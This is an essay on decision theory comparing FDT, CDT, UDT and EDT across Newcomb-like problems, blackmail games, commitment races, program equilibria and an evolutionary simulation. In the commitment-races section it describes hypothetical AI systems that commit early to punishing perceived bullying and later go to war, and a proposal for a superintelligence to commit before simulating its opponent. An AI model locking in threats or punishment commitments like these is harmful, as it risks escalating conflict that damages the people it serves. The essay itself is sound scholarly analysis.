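Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes a problem that seems fair by either definition, although one can build a version of it to defeat any theory. The agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Someone has worked out what a chosen theory, say FDT, permits in this problem. She left the opaque box empty if FDT permits taking it, and otherwise put $2,000 in it. The agent knows all this.

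If FDT recommended the opaque box, its followers would get nothing, so it recommends the transparent one and they get $1,000. A CDT agent can infer from this that the opaque box contains $2,000, and take it. Any other theory in FDT's place would also lose to some rival. If the theory recommends only one box, agents who take the other do better by $1,000. If the theory permits either, the opaque box is empty, and someone who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as the theory's followers.

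Nobody predicts the agent or checks which theory it follows. Everyone finds the same boxes and gets the same amount for the same choice, so a defender of FDT can't say that CDT agents had better opportunities. (Fred's dog owner, who paid him according to what FDT recommends, raises a similar difficulty.)

Yudkowsky and Soares had noticed a similar problem, and they give it as one reason they have no exact definition of a fair problem. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the FDT agent should be compared with a CDT agent facing a copy of a CDT agent, but they don't know how to find the matching problem in general.

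Skalse's problem can be turned into an equivalent problem for CDT by replacing FDT with CDT in the description. When each theory faces its own version, FDT does as well as possible, since no theory that recommends a single box can earn more than $1,000 in the version built around that theory. CDT has trouble giving stable advice in its own version. If it recommends the transparent box, the opaque one contains $2,000 and is the better choice, and if it recommends the opaque box, that box is empty.

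Skalse also considers the reply that the two agents face different problems because they know different things. An FDT agent that knows its own theory can infer that the opaque box would be empty if FDT permitted taking it. A CDT agent's choice gives it no such information. But the same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent and an EDT agent that know their own theories can predict their own choices, and so draw different conclusions about what is in the opaque box. If that means they face different problems, the one-boxer's wealth doesn't show that it did better in the same problem.

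One could also say that FDT gives its followers the right advice, since they would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. The CDT agent who takes the $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. Skalse points out that which choice is rational would then depend on which theory the agent already follows, and suspects this amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

### Newcomb's Revenge

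In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, the demon fills the opaque box for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's mind reader. Schwarz sees no reason to call Newcomb's Revenge less fair than the ordinary problem. Both demons give a million to people with a certain disposition, which is one-boxing in the ordinary problem and two-boxing in Newcomb's Revenge.

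A defender of FDT can reply that the demon in Newcomb's problem predicts the choice the participant is about to make, whereas in the Revenge she predicts a choice the participant may never face, and everyone in the Revenge should take both boxes whatever she has predicted. A causal decision theorist will answer that taking one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't affect the contents either. So whether the difference matters depends partly on whether one already accepts FDT's way of comparing acts.

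The engineer can leave that question open and ask how likely her machine is to meet each demon. Let λ be the probability that it faces Newcomb's problem, and 1 − λ the probability that it faces the Revenge. Suppose both demons predict perfectly, and the machine takes both boxes in the Revenge.

| What the machine would do in Newcomb's problem | Gets in Newcomb's problem | Gets in the Revenge | Lifetime score |
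|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | λ × $1,000,000 + (1 − λ) × $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | λ × $1,000 + (1 − λ) × $1,001,000 |

The one-boxing disposition gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge. It has the higher lifetime score when

λ × $999,000 > (1 − λ) × $1,000,000

which means that λ must exceed 1,000/1,999, or about 0.5003. The threshold is slightly above one half because a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem.

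The predictors' accuracy matters too. If Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time and the Revenge demon only 60%, the one-boxing machine gains $979,000 on average in Newcomb's problem and loses $200,000 in the Revenge. One-boxing is then better if λ is above about 0.17. The Revenge demon's accuracy may also be harder to establish, because her forecast is about a problem that her participant isn't facing, whereas Newcomb's predictor finds out straight away whether she was right.

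### What FDT would do if it expected both demons

The calculation so far assumes that an FDT agent always takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but an agent that knew about both demons might take two. A UDT agent, for example, scores each output across all the programs that might be running its world, as Wei Dai explained in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

Suppose the agent sees that it is in Newcomb's problem. A UDT agent still takes the Revenge into account, because the demon there would have examined what the agent does when it sees this. If λ is 0.5, one-boxing is worth $500,500 and two-boxing $501,000, so the UDT agent takes both boxes. If λ is 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,100 and two-boxing $101,000, so it takes only one. In the Revenge, it takes both boxes for both values of λ.

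A CDT agent always takes both boxes. If λ is the true probability, a UDT agent therefore has the same lifetime score as a CDT agent when λ is below the threshold and a higher score when λ is above it, although it does worse in the Revenge whenever it is a one-boxer. A UDT agent with the wrong probabilities can do much worse overall. If it believes that λ is 0.9 when it is really 0.1, it becomes a one-boxer and gets $100,900 on average instead of $901,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement that the agent's beliefs be accurate would exclude this case.

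FDT's answer is less clear. It depends on whether FDT's outputs in other problems stay fixed when an agent supposes a different output in this one, a question Schwarz raises.

Suppose they do, and the FDT agent considers each problem by itself. In Newcomb's problem, it one-boxes. In the Revenge, it treats its one-boxing in Newcomb's problem as settled, so it expects the opaque box to be empty and takes both boxes for $1,000. A CDT agent gets $1,001,000. On this reading, Newcomb's Revenge is a counterexample to the claim that FDT always does at least as well as CDT, and a defender of the claim has to exclude the problem as unfair.

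Now suppose the agent chooses its outputs for both problems together. It can no longer treat one-boxing as settled, because that is part of the choice, and it makes the same choices as the UDT agent. The Revenge is then only a possible situation with some probability. An agent that expected to meet only the Revenge demon would be a two-boxer and would get $1,001,000, like a CDT agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version of FDT selects whole policies, which fits the second reading if a policy covers both problems. An agent that chooses one output at a time can also reach the UDT agent's answer if it takes the Revenge demon into account when choosing its output for Newcomb's problem. It can then take that output as given in the Revenge, because it has already considered the demon.

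On the second reading, however, FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem depends on how likely the agent originally thought it was that they would meet a different demon instead. This is true even if the agent knows that they face Newcomb's problem and that the predictor is reliable, so FDT no longer always recommends one-boxing. Schwarz had worried that FDT might recommend an act because of advantages in a different decision problem, and on this reading it does.

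### Whether the test assumes its answer

A precise definition of fairness would have to say what it means for an outcome to depend on what the agent does. Schwarz argues that supporters of each decision theory will prefer their own kind of dependence. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. A supporter of EDT can say that evidential dependence is what matters, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT.

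In one version of the smoking lesion problem, the pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get fatal cancer 99% of the time, and others 1% of the time. If 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, smokers survive 20.6% of the time and non-smokers 79.4%, so an EDT agent values smoking at $207,000 and not smoking at $794,000. CDT and FDT agents hold the chance of a lesion fixed while comparing the options, so they value smoking at $1,000 more than not smoking. The EDT agent therefore doesn't smoke and the CDT and FDT agents do, and each makes the best choice by its own calculation.

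Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents get more utility in the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill adds that doing best in a class of problems is a weak argument for FDT if nobody can define the class or explain why it is interesting.

A defender of FDT can answer part of this charge by considering, as Sjölander does, what would change if people decided differently. This comparison separates problems involving predictors from those involving lesions in a way that a causal decision theorist can accept. It doesn't justify everything FDT does, because forecasts made before people changed how they decide would stay the same.

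Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different kind of test. They agree that no theory can always earn the most, since someone could reward agents just for using a rival. They find it more worrying when an agent loses money voluntarily, meaning that it could have walked away without a loss. Rewarding agents for using another theory doesn't cause such a loss, and neither does Newcomb's Revenge, where the one-boxer still leaves with $1,000. A CDT agent does lose money voluntarily when it buys one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's two boxes.

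To apply this test, we must also decide when to start counting gains and losses. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an FDT agent pays the $1,000 after reaching the city, even though it could then keep the money. This is a voluntary loss if we count from the city, but if we count from the desert, it is the price of a rescue the agent could not have gotten for free.

### Which demons people actually meet

The best reply to the charge of circularity is the commenter's point to Schwarz that people judge one another's character all the time while revenge demons are rare, which would make λ high. This reply doesn't need a definition of fairness. People have an obvious reason to behave like Newcomb's predictor. A lender, for example, gains by finding borrowers who will repay, but gains nothing by seeking out those who would cheat somebody else.

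Soares (2014), in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, argues that people face Newcomblike problems all the time, and that perfect mind readers only make them easier to see. People form impressions of each other within moments, partly from facial expressions that are hard to control, and use those impressions to choose employees, roommates and business partners. While working at Google, Soares sometimes needed half a dozen team leaders to approve a project, and he pitched it differently to each based on how he expected them to decide. The problem arises even when the information is imperfect, as long as someone who was going to act differently would have given off different signals.

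His example is a job interview. A candidate who seems confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether they then act boldly or timidly. One who seems shy gets nothing for acting timidly and is laughed at for acting boldly, which is as bad as losing $10. Once the interviewer has formed an impression, acting timidly is never worse and is sometimes $10 better. But people who are going to act timidly seem shy beforehand, so a candidate who reasons this way doesn't get the job.

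If a candidate's demeanor matches their later behavior with probability *a*, acting boldly is the better rule when

*a* × $100,000 − (1 − *a*) × $10 > (1 − *a*) × $100,000

This holds when *a* is above about 0.500025, so demeanor would need to be only a slightly better guide than a coin toss. But the calculation assumes that a candidate who adopted the bold rule would look more confident. If shyness comes from temperament and doesn't depend on what the candidate plans to do, acting boldly just adds a chance of being laughed at.

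*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* is more cautious about human predictors. It grants that a perceptive person's impression of someone has a real connection to how that person decides, but says that gut instinct is limited. The agent would like to convey that it will take one box if the predictor is perceptive enough to see this, and both boxes otherwise. This is hard to convey unless the two know each other well, so the post suggests that the agent will usually take both boxes and that the predictor will foresee this.

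Soares also concedes that people generally handle such situations well without a new decision theory, because they value honor, fairness and being nice. Schwarz gave the commenter a similar answer.

Revenge demons are plausibly rare, but milder versions exist. Someone recruiting for a fraud, for example, rewards people because they would betray a partner's trust in a different situation. A reputation for refusing blackmail could also hurt an agent if employers or business partners take it as a sign of a vindictive temper and stay away. In the example with the 95% accurate blackmailer, refusing is no longer worthwhile if the refuser loses opportunities worth more than 0.5 for each potential blackmailer.

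## When the other side also chooses its rule

The engineer's calculation treats the share of blackmailers who threaten everyone as fixed. But blackmailers can choose how to operate, or build machines to make threats for them, and their best strategy depends on how their targets respond. The engineer then has to consider what a rival engineer will build.

### A game between two designers

Suppose one designer builds a target that either pays or refuses when threatened. Another builds a blackmailer that either threatens only the targets it expects to pay, or threatens everyone and carries out the threat against those who refuse. For now, the blackmailer predicts perfectly. If the target pays, it loses 1 and the blackmailer gains 1. If it refuses a threat, it loses 9 and the blackmailer loses 5. Without a threat, both get 0. The table lists the target's payoff first.

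| | Blackmailer threatens only expected payers | Blackmailer threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Target refuses | 0, 0 | −9, −5 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither designer could do better by changing only their own machine. In one, the target refuses and the blackmailer is selective, so it makes no threat. In the other, the blackmailer threatens everyone and the target pays, because refusing would leave it 8 worse off.

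With perfect prediction, a blackmailer facing a payer earns the same whether it threatens everyone or only those it predicts will pay, so the outcome in which the agent pays is a little fragile. That outcome is more stable if the blackmailer is right only 95% of the time. A selective blackmailer then fails to threaten 5% of payers and earns 0.95 on average, while one that threatens everyone earns 1.

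The target's designer can't tell from the lifetime score which outcome to expect. As before, refusing is better if the chance of meeting an indiscriminate blackmailer is below one in nine. But that chance depends on the other designer, who is trying to guess what the target will do. The two designers also want different outcomes, so they can't pick one that is better for both.

If there are many designers on each side, the outcome depends largely on which rules they start with. With 95% accuracy, refusing is better when fewer than about 5.9% of blackmailers threaten everyone, and threatening everyone is better when fewer than about 1% of targets refuse. A population of payers and indiscriminate blackmailers can therefore persist, as can one of refusers and selective blackmailers.

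### What a refusal costs the blackmailer

The post that proposed pragmatic FDT compares Bomb with a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data. The company can then pay $100 to get the data back, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and suffer a large loss, which corresponds to taking Left with the bomb in it. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted a hack and attracted bad publicity and police attention. The extortionist therefore predicts the company's response before attacking, and leaves the company alone if it expects a refusal.

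The comparison with extortion adds only the extortionist's loss from being refused to Bomb. That loss gives the extortionist a reason to spare people who would refuse, while MacAskill's predictor has no stated reason to spare people who would take Left.

In the designers' game, this cost makes it worthwhile for the blackmailer to be selective. If a refusal cost the blackmailer nothing, threatening everyone would never earn it less than threatening selectively, and would earn it more whenever its predictions were imperfect and some targets paid. Refusing would then give a target little protection. An extortionist that could sell the data of companies that refused might even prefer a refusal.

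The size of the cost matters as well. In the blackmail case in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, making the threat is only slightly costly. Suppose each threat costs the blackmailer 0.05 and a refusal costs nothing more. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly would still avoid refusers, but one who is right 95% of the time would threaten everyone unless at least half of all targets refused. If each refusal cost the blackmailer another 5, it would take only about 1% of targets refusing to stop him from threatening everyone. In Schwarz's story, Stormy has more to lose than the effort of making a threat, because Donald's refusal exposes her as a blackmailer.

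The comparison gives a reasonable defence of refusing a selective extortionist. But it assumes that the extortionist is selective (the left-hand column of the table) and doesn't show that an extortionist would choose to be.

*The Blackmail Equation* describes a model of Yudkowsky's in which a stranger threatens to reveal a countess's affair with a baron unless she pays him. If he can credibly commit himself to carrying out the threat, she will generally pay, so he never has to reveal anything. The same threat works if the blackmailer is the baron, even though revealing the affair would ruin him too. The harm a blackmailer would suffer if the countess refused protects her only if he considers her likely response before committing himself.

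### Racing to commit

Each designer would therefore like to fix a rule first and let the other see it. If the target's designer goes first, she builds a refuser, and the other designer does best with a selective blackmailer. If the blackmailer's designer goes first, he builds one that threatens everyone, and the target pays. If both fix their rules without knowing the other's choice, they get −9 and −5.

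*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a danger for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation arose. They will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry enough about their reputation. Kokotajlo compares them to players of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

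Which agent goes first depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments before making its own, not on which acts earlier. An agent will adapt to whatever it has learned, so each has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other, even though more thought would lead to better commitments.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

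The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose A and B are dividing $10, and A has no use for more than $4. The Nash solution gives A $4 and B $6, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about $2.86 and B about $7.14. If each insists on the standard that favours it, their demands total about $11.14.

The race can end badly even if neither designer is foolish. Suppose each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has already committed. A target that commits to refusing then expects to lose 0.9, which is better than paying 1. A blackmailer that commits to threatening everyone expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, which is better than getting nothing from a target that refuses. So both commit, and both lose. DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents can find the risk of conflict worthwhile beforehand even though conflict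 harms them all, but expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

Adopting UDT or FDT doesn't end the commitment race. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a whole set of commitments at once. An updateless agent can make these commitments conditional, so it needn't overlook obvious contingencies. But as DiGiovanni points out, it still has an incentive to make its decisions depend less on the other side's. A blackmailer can also use FDT's reasoning. It could carry out its threat at a loss of 5 when a target refuses, because a policy of carrying out threats gets it paid.

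Yudkowsky thinks only agents who behave foolishly towards a committed opponent get into such races. If someone demanded $6 out of $10 when he thought $5 was fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side would then get slightly less than $5 on average, however early it had committed to its demand.

A machine that refuses blackmail at random, as in the earlier example, works in much the same way. If it refuses 20% of threats in the designers' game, a blackmailer that threatens everyone gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on average. If the threat comes anyway, the machine loses 2.6 on average, instead of the 9 it would lose by always refusing.

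This makes a clash less damaging, but one can still happen, because a blackmailer that fixed its rule before learning about the target will threaten it regardless. Its designer may also have reasoned that a machine willing to compromise would lose bargaining power. Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that truly rational agents would probably cope, but isn't confident that the AI systems people build will be like that. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

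In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could resist the other side's influence by committing before it simulates that side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Another suggestion is a compulsory waiting period, after which each side can confirm or withdraw its commitment in light of what others have decided. That could start a new race to confirm first.

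### Reasoning as if one moved first

A designer can also cause a clash by assuming that the other side will adapt when it won't. Gibbard (1992) describes this mistake in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. The standard requirement on a strategy X is that no alternative does better than X against the best reply to X. Gibbard contrasts this with a "silly" requirement, which compares how X does against the best reply to X with how each alternative Y does against the best reply to Y. Using this requirement means assuming that the opponent will see any choice and respond to it. If two drivers in Chicken choose at the same moment and both follow it, they both drive straight and crash.

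In the designers' game, under the silly requirement, one designer builds a refuser and the other builds a blackmailer that threatens everyone, so they get −9 and −5. The standard requirement allows both stable outcomes but doesn't determine which one occurs.

A target's designer can properly compare refusing with paying if the blackmailer's designer will study the finished target before building the blackmailer. The comparison fails if the blackmailer's rule is already fixed. FDT doesn't remove this difficulty. A blackmailer may run the target's decision function, forecast a refusal, and still carry out the threat, because its rule for using the forecast doesn't depend on the target's function.

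*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes an algorithm from asymptotic decision theory (ADT) that makes this mistake against its own copy. ADT chooses a strategy by calculating how well each would do in a model of the problem. In Chicken, the algorithm models its copy as an opponent that learns to respond to whatever strategy the algorithm is testing. Driving straight looks best because the modeled opponent learns to swerve. The copy makes the same calculation, so both drive straight and crash.

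According to the post, the fault lies in the model, not in choosing strategies. A model with the same strategy in both cars would have predicted the crash. ADT selects the most optimistic model that matches reality when the ADT agent itself is plugged into the model. The post tentatively suggests testing each model with the strategy the agent finally selects, which would rule out a model that predicts a better outcome than that strategy can achieve.

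### FDT in games with different roles

Knowing how the other reasons may not be enough for two FDT agents to avoid a clash. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's main formula, FDT can fail even against an exact copy if the two agents have different roles.

A critic on LessWrong describes a prisoner's dilemma in which chance makes one copy the guard and the other the inmate. The guard gets 1 more than the inmate would get if their choices were swapped. With the payoffs from the earlier dilemma, the guard gets 3 and the inmate 2 if both cooperate, and they get 2 and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 4 as guard or 3 as inmate, while a lone cooperator gets 1 as guard or 0 as inmate.

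An FDT agent that learns it is the guard decides what its function should return on the input "guard". The other copy's act is the same function's output on the input "inmate". The function can return different acts for different inputs, so the guard treats the inmate's act as fixed and gains 1 by defecting. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect.

Before learning its role, an agent that will defect expects 1.5, while one that will cooperate in either role expects 2.5. An agent that knew the game was coming would therefore not choose to follow this version of FDT, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. The problem remains even if both outputs depend on some deeper computation, because the formula sets one output directly, and Pearl's operation cuts that output off from whatever normally produces it.

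The reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies. A policy specifies what to do in both roles. Cooperating in both is worth 2.5 on average, defecting in both 1.5, and cooperating in only one 2, so this version cooperates in both. The critic accepted the reply but was somewhat disappointed that the paper's formula leaves out such an important feature. Wei Dai had earlier repaired UDT in much the same way. The objection holds for the printed formula but not for the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

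Choosing policies helps less in the designers' game. Suppose chance makes one copy the target and the other the blackmailer. A policy of refusing as the target and threatening everyone as the blackmailer gives each copy −7 on average, so a policy-choosing agent avoids it. The other three combinations all average 0, because a payment moves 1 from one copy to the other. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the outcome without blackmail unless payments or threats waste something. Also, in most real cases the blackmailer and the target don't share a decision function, so neither can choose a policy for both.

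### Programs that read each other's code

The designers could also let their machines inspect each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by replacing only its own.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program has exactly the same text and defects otherwise. The two programs then cooperate, and neither player gains by switching, because the other program would defect and the player who switched would get at most the payoff for mutual defection. This doesn't require FDT, since the program a player submits causally affects what the other program does. DiGiovanni notes that AI systems can cooperate by reading each other's code without following an acausal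 decision theory.

Tennenholtz proves a general result about which payoffs such programs can sustain. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can:

vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of [max over i's strategies of uᵢ]

A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly randomized, produces it. It is individually rational if every player i gets at least vᵢ. The theorem is that program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. To sustain them, all players submit the same program, which plays its player's agreed part if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the others' programs hold that player to its threat point.

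In the designers' game, the target's threat point is −1 because its best response to a blackmailer that threatens everyone is to pay. The blackmailer's is 0 because its best response to a target that refuses is to threaten selectively. By the theorem, readable code therefore allows both stable outcomes and every division between them, but doesn't determine which one occurs. For example, the target could pay half the time, for payoffs of −0.5 to the target and +0.5 to the blackmailer.

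It can reproduce the commitment race. Suppose the target's designer submits a program written to enforce the outcome without threats, and the blackmailer's designer submits one written to enforce payment. The texts differ, so each program punishes the other. The target refuses, the blackmailer threatens everyone, and they get −9 and −5 respectively.

Matching exact texts is also fragile, since two programs that behave identically may fail to cooperate if their texts differ. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that simulate each other. One such program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the chain ends. If ε is 0.01, the chain lasts about a hundred steps on average.

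The method gets harder with three players. Each program may have to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and for small ε the simulations multiply instead of dying out. Simulation also doesn't settle which bargain the programs should aim for when the players want different bargains.

### Players whose intentions may leak

Most agents can't read each other's code, but they may still reveal something about their decisions. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) studies players who believe that others might detect a change in their strategy and respond to it. In one example, two firms are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing gains r and being sued costs a larger amount p, so a firm whose decision stays secret does better by suing. But each firm has to discuss the matter with its board, and its decision leaks to the other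 firm with probability ε. If the other firm would respond to a leak by suing, then suing isn't worthwhile when pε is greater than r. With r = 1 and p = 20, this happens when the probability of a leak is above 5%.

Halpern and Pass also ask what players could do if all were rational, each believed the others would stay rational even if she changed her strategy, each believed that the others believed this, and so on. They prove that these players could use exactly the strategies that survive repeated deletion of minimax dominated strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if another strategy's worst payoff is better than the first strategy's best payoff, given the strategies the other players have left. Cooperation survives in the firms' game because the worst payoff from suing, −19, is not better than the best payoff from cooperating, 0.

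In the designers' game, this procedure deletes nothing. The target always gets −1 by paying and between −9 and 0 by refusing. The blackmailer gets between −5 and 1 by threatening everyone and either 0 or 1 by being selective. These assumptions about rationality therefore allow even a threat that the target refuses.

Their version of equilibrium also requires individually rational payoffs, which excludes the refused threat but allows the other three combinations. One of these, a target paying a selective blackmailer, is unstable when strategies stay hidden. The target pays because it believes the blackmailer would notice a switch to refusing and start threatening everyone. But the blackmailer would lose 5 by threatening a refuser, so the target has little reason to believe this unless the blackmailer has already committed to it.

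## Evidence on whether known refusers do better

An engineer's gain from building a refuser depends on how often the machine will meet people who read its disposition before deciding how to treat it, and on how well they read it. Soares and Schwarz disagree about this less than it first appears.

In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares argues that most interactions between people resemble Newcomb's problem, because people constantly reveal how they are going to act. But Soares grants that in many cases this information doesn't change the payoffs enough to matter. Newcomblike situations can therefore be common even if following CDT seldom makes anyone much worse off.

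Soares's most concrete evidence of harm is two acquaintances who are unreliable, can't hold down a job, and blame bad luck. Both believe they are taking the best available action whenever they let someone down. Neither can seem reliable while being unreliable, so Soares thinks both would gain by becoming trustworthy. CDT might well give them the same advice, though, because letting down one employer causally affects what the next one hears. Soares also gives a cleaner test, in which a driver whose car has broken down on a rainy night hopes a stranger will let him into a farmhouse. The driver has no reputation there, so the stranger can judge him only by his face and manner.

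Schwarz accepts that cases structurally similar to blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma are arguably common, and were throughout human evolution, but he thinks agents can handle them through pride or kindness, without FDT. The remaining dispute is mostly about how a purely selfish agent should reason, and Schwarz allows that such an agent might do better over a lifetime with FDT. Neither side offers any numbers.

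Other philosophers have looked for realistic cases and found few. Schwarz reports in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that Ahmed, in a book on evidential decision theory, admits only versions of the prisoner's dilemma. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a talk, argues that cases where decision rules disagree are rare, and that one can often deal with them by changing other parts of the problem description. (Giving Donald some pride would be a change of this kind.)

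Schwarz thinks that even Newcomb's original problem isn't that unrealistic, because a person faces it as long as they believe that someone has predicted their choice. That belief is enough to make the theories give different advice, but one-boxers' advantage in lifetime score depends on a real predictor. If an experimenter convinces people that she has predicted their choices and then fills half of the boxes at random, two-boxers will leave with $1,000 more on average.

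### A simulation of FDT and CDT agents

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated competition between agents following the two theories. Agents play a game many times and add up their earnings. After each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, with a preference for high earners, and removes 1%, with a preference for low earners. It also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random. Topper left out EDT agents because of the theory's problems and unpopularity.

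The main game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of Defectors, Cooperators and FDT agents. Defectors stand in for CDT agents, who always defect in a single round. Before playing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise.

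Topper's formulas give these average payoffs for the first generation:

| | Against a Defector | Against a Cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector (CDT) | 4 | 10 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.30 | 3.1 |
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than Defectors against the other two types, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake. Their whole advantage comes from meeting one another. Over 750 generations they took over the population.

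The advantage disappears when the signal is inaccurate. In runs of 2,000 generations with a signal that was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile, so they defected and spread at the same rate as CDT agents. They began to outcompete CDT agents when accuracy reached about 65%. Topper also did six runs with random payoffs that kept the game a prisoner's dilemma, and judged that FDT's success held up well.

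When CDT agents started with about nine tenths of the population, FDT still won, and Topper concludes that FDT can invade a population of CDT agents but not the reverse. This result is less impressive because mutation seems to have brought FDT to the point where it began to earn more. Without mutation, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. With mutation, FDT agents started cooperating only when the two groups were roughly equal in size. Until then they behaved just like CDT agents, so selection can't have favoured them, but random changes of type push any population towards equal shares.

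Topper's second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, played against a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The prizes are 10,000 and 1,000, so FDT agents earn 9,910 on average and CDT agents 1,100. In a population of 3,000, FDT spread so quickly that the result after 200 generations was the same even when all the agents started out using CDT.

Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, with the accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. This is about what the arithmetic predicts. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, leaving the small prize *L* behind for a better chance of the large prize *H* is worthwhile when

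*L* / *H* < 2 − 1/*p*

At an accuracy of 70%, for example, FDT agents leave the small prize only if it is less than about 57% of the large one. If the two prizes are drawn independently from Topper's range, and the larger is used as *H*, this is true about 61% of the time. In the remaining cases FDT agents take both boxes, as CDT agents do, so the two theories do equally well.

In the last game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. The population contains FDT agents, CDT agents and agents who guess at random. At the start, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is the target, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settles at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents, even when CDT agents start at 80%.

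### What the simulation assumes

The guessing contest provides little evidence about CDT. Topper's CDT agents estimate the average from the guesses of the random guessers and the FDT agents, and ignore the other CDT agents, who make up a third of the population. CDT doesn't require this, because an agent can treat other people's guesses as independent of its own and still try to predict them. If every CDT agent predicted them correctly, the CDT and FDT agents would all guess 20, which would be the target, and neither group would have an advantage. Topper concedes that the CDT agents' behaviour is rather shallow.

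Other results follow almost directly from the set-up. FDT agents with the same signal always act alike and know this, which guarantees that their calculation is correct. They cooperate only when it benefits them and otherwise act as CDT agents would. Such an agent can hardly do worse than a CDT agent in the same game, and the simulation mainly shows how quickly it gains an advantage.

The signal also reveals an agent's type, and no type in the population can fake it. A single imitator that sent the FDT signal but always defected would get 4 from Defectors, 10 from Cooperators and 9.4 from FDT agents, for an average of 7.8 in the first generation. That is more than the FDT agents' 6.8, so the outcome might be quite different if imitators could evolve.

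Schwarz prefers an agent who follows CDT but cares about others. With the simulation's payoffs, cooperating adds 3 to the two players' total whatever the other player does, so a CDT agent who valued the other's payoff as much as its own would always cooperate. That makes it equivalent to the simulation's Cooperators, who earn less than half as much as FDT agents. If it instead cared only about players who appeared to be of its own type, and it replaced the FDT agents, it would make the same choices as they do and earn the same 6.8. The simulation therefore counts against caring about everyone equally, but doesn't distinguish FDT from more selective concern.

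The simulation doesn't separate FDT from EDT either. An EDT agent that knew its fellow EDT agents reasoned as it does would treat its own cooperation as evidence of theirs, and would get the same figures in the prisoner's dilemma. In the transparent-box game, an ordinary EDT agent takes both boxes once it sees that they are full, but an EDT agent that chose a whole strategy before looking would take only one. Topper's FDT agents are therefore arguably just EDT agents that choose strategies instead of single acts. A defender of FDT can answer that the theory adds this choice of strategies, since only an EDT agent would have to commit itself before seeing the boxes. But selection in the simulation depends only on how agents behave, so it can't favour either description.

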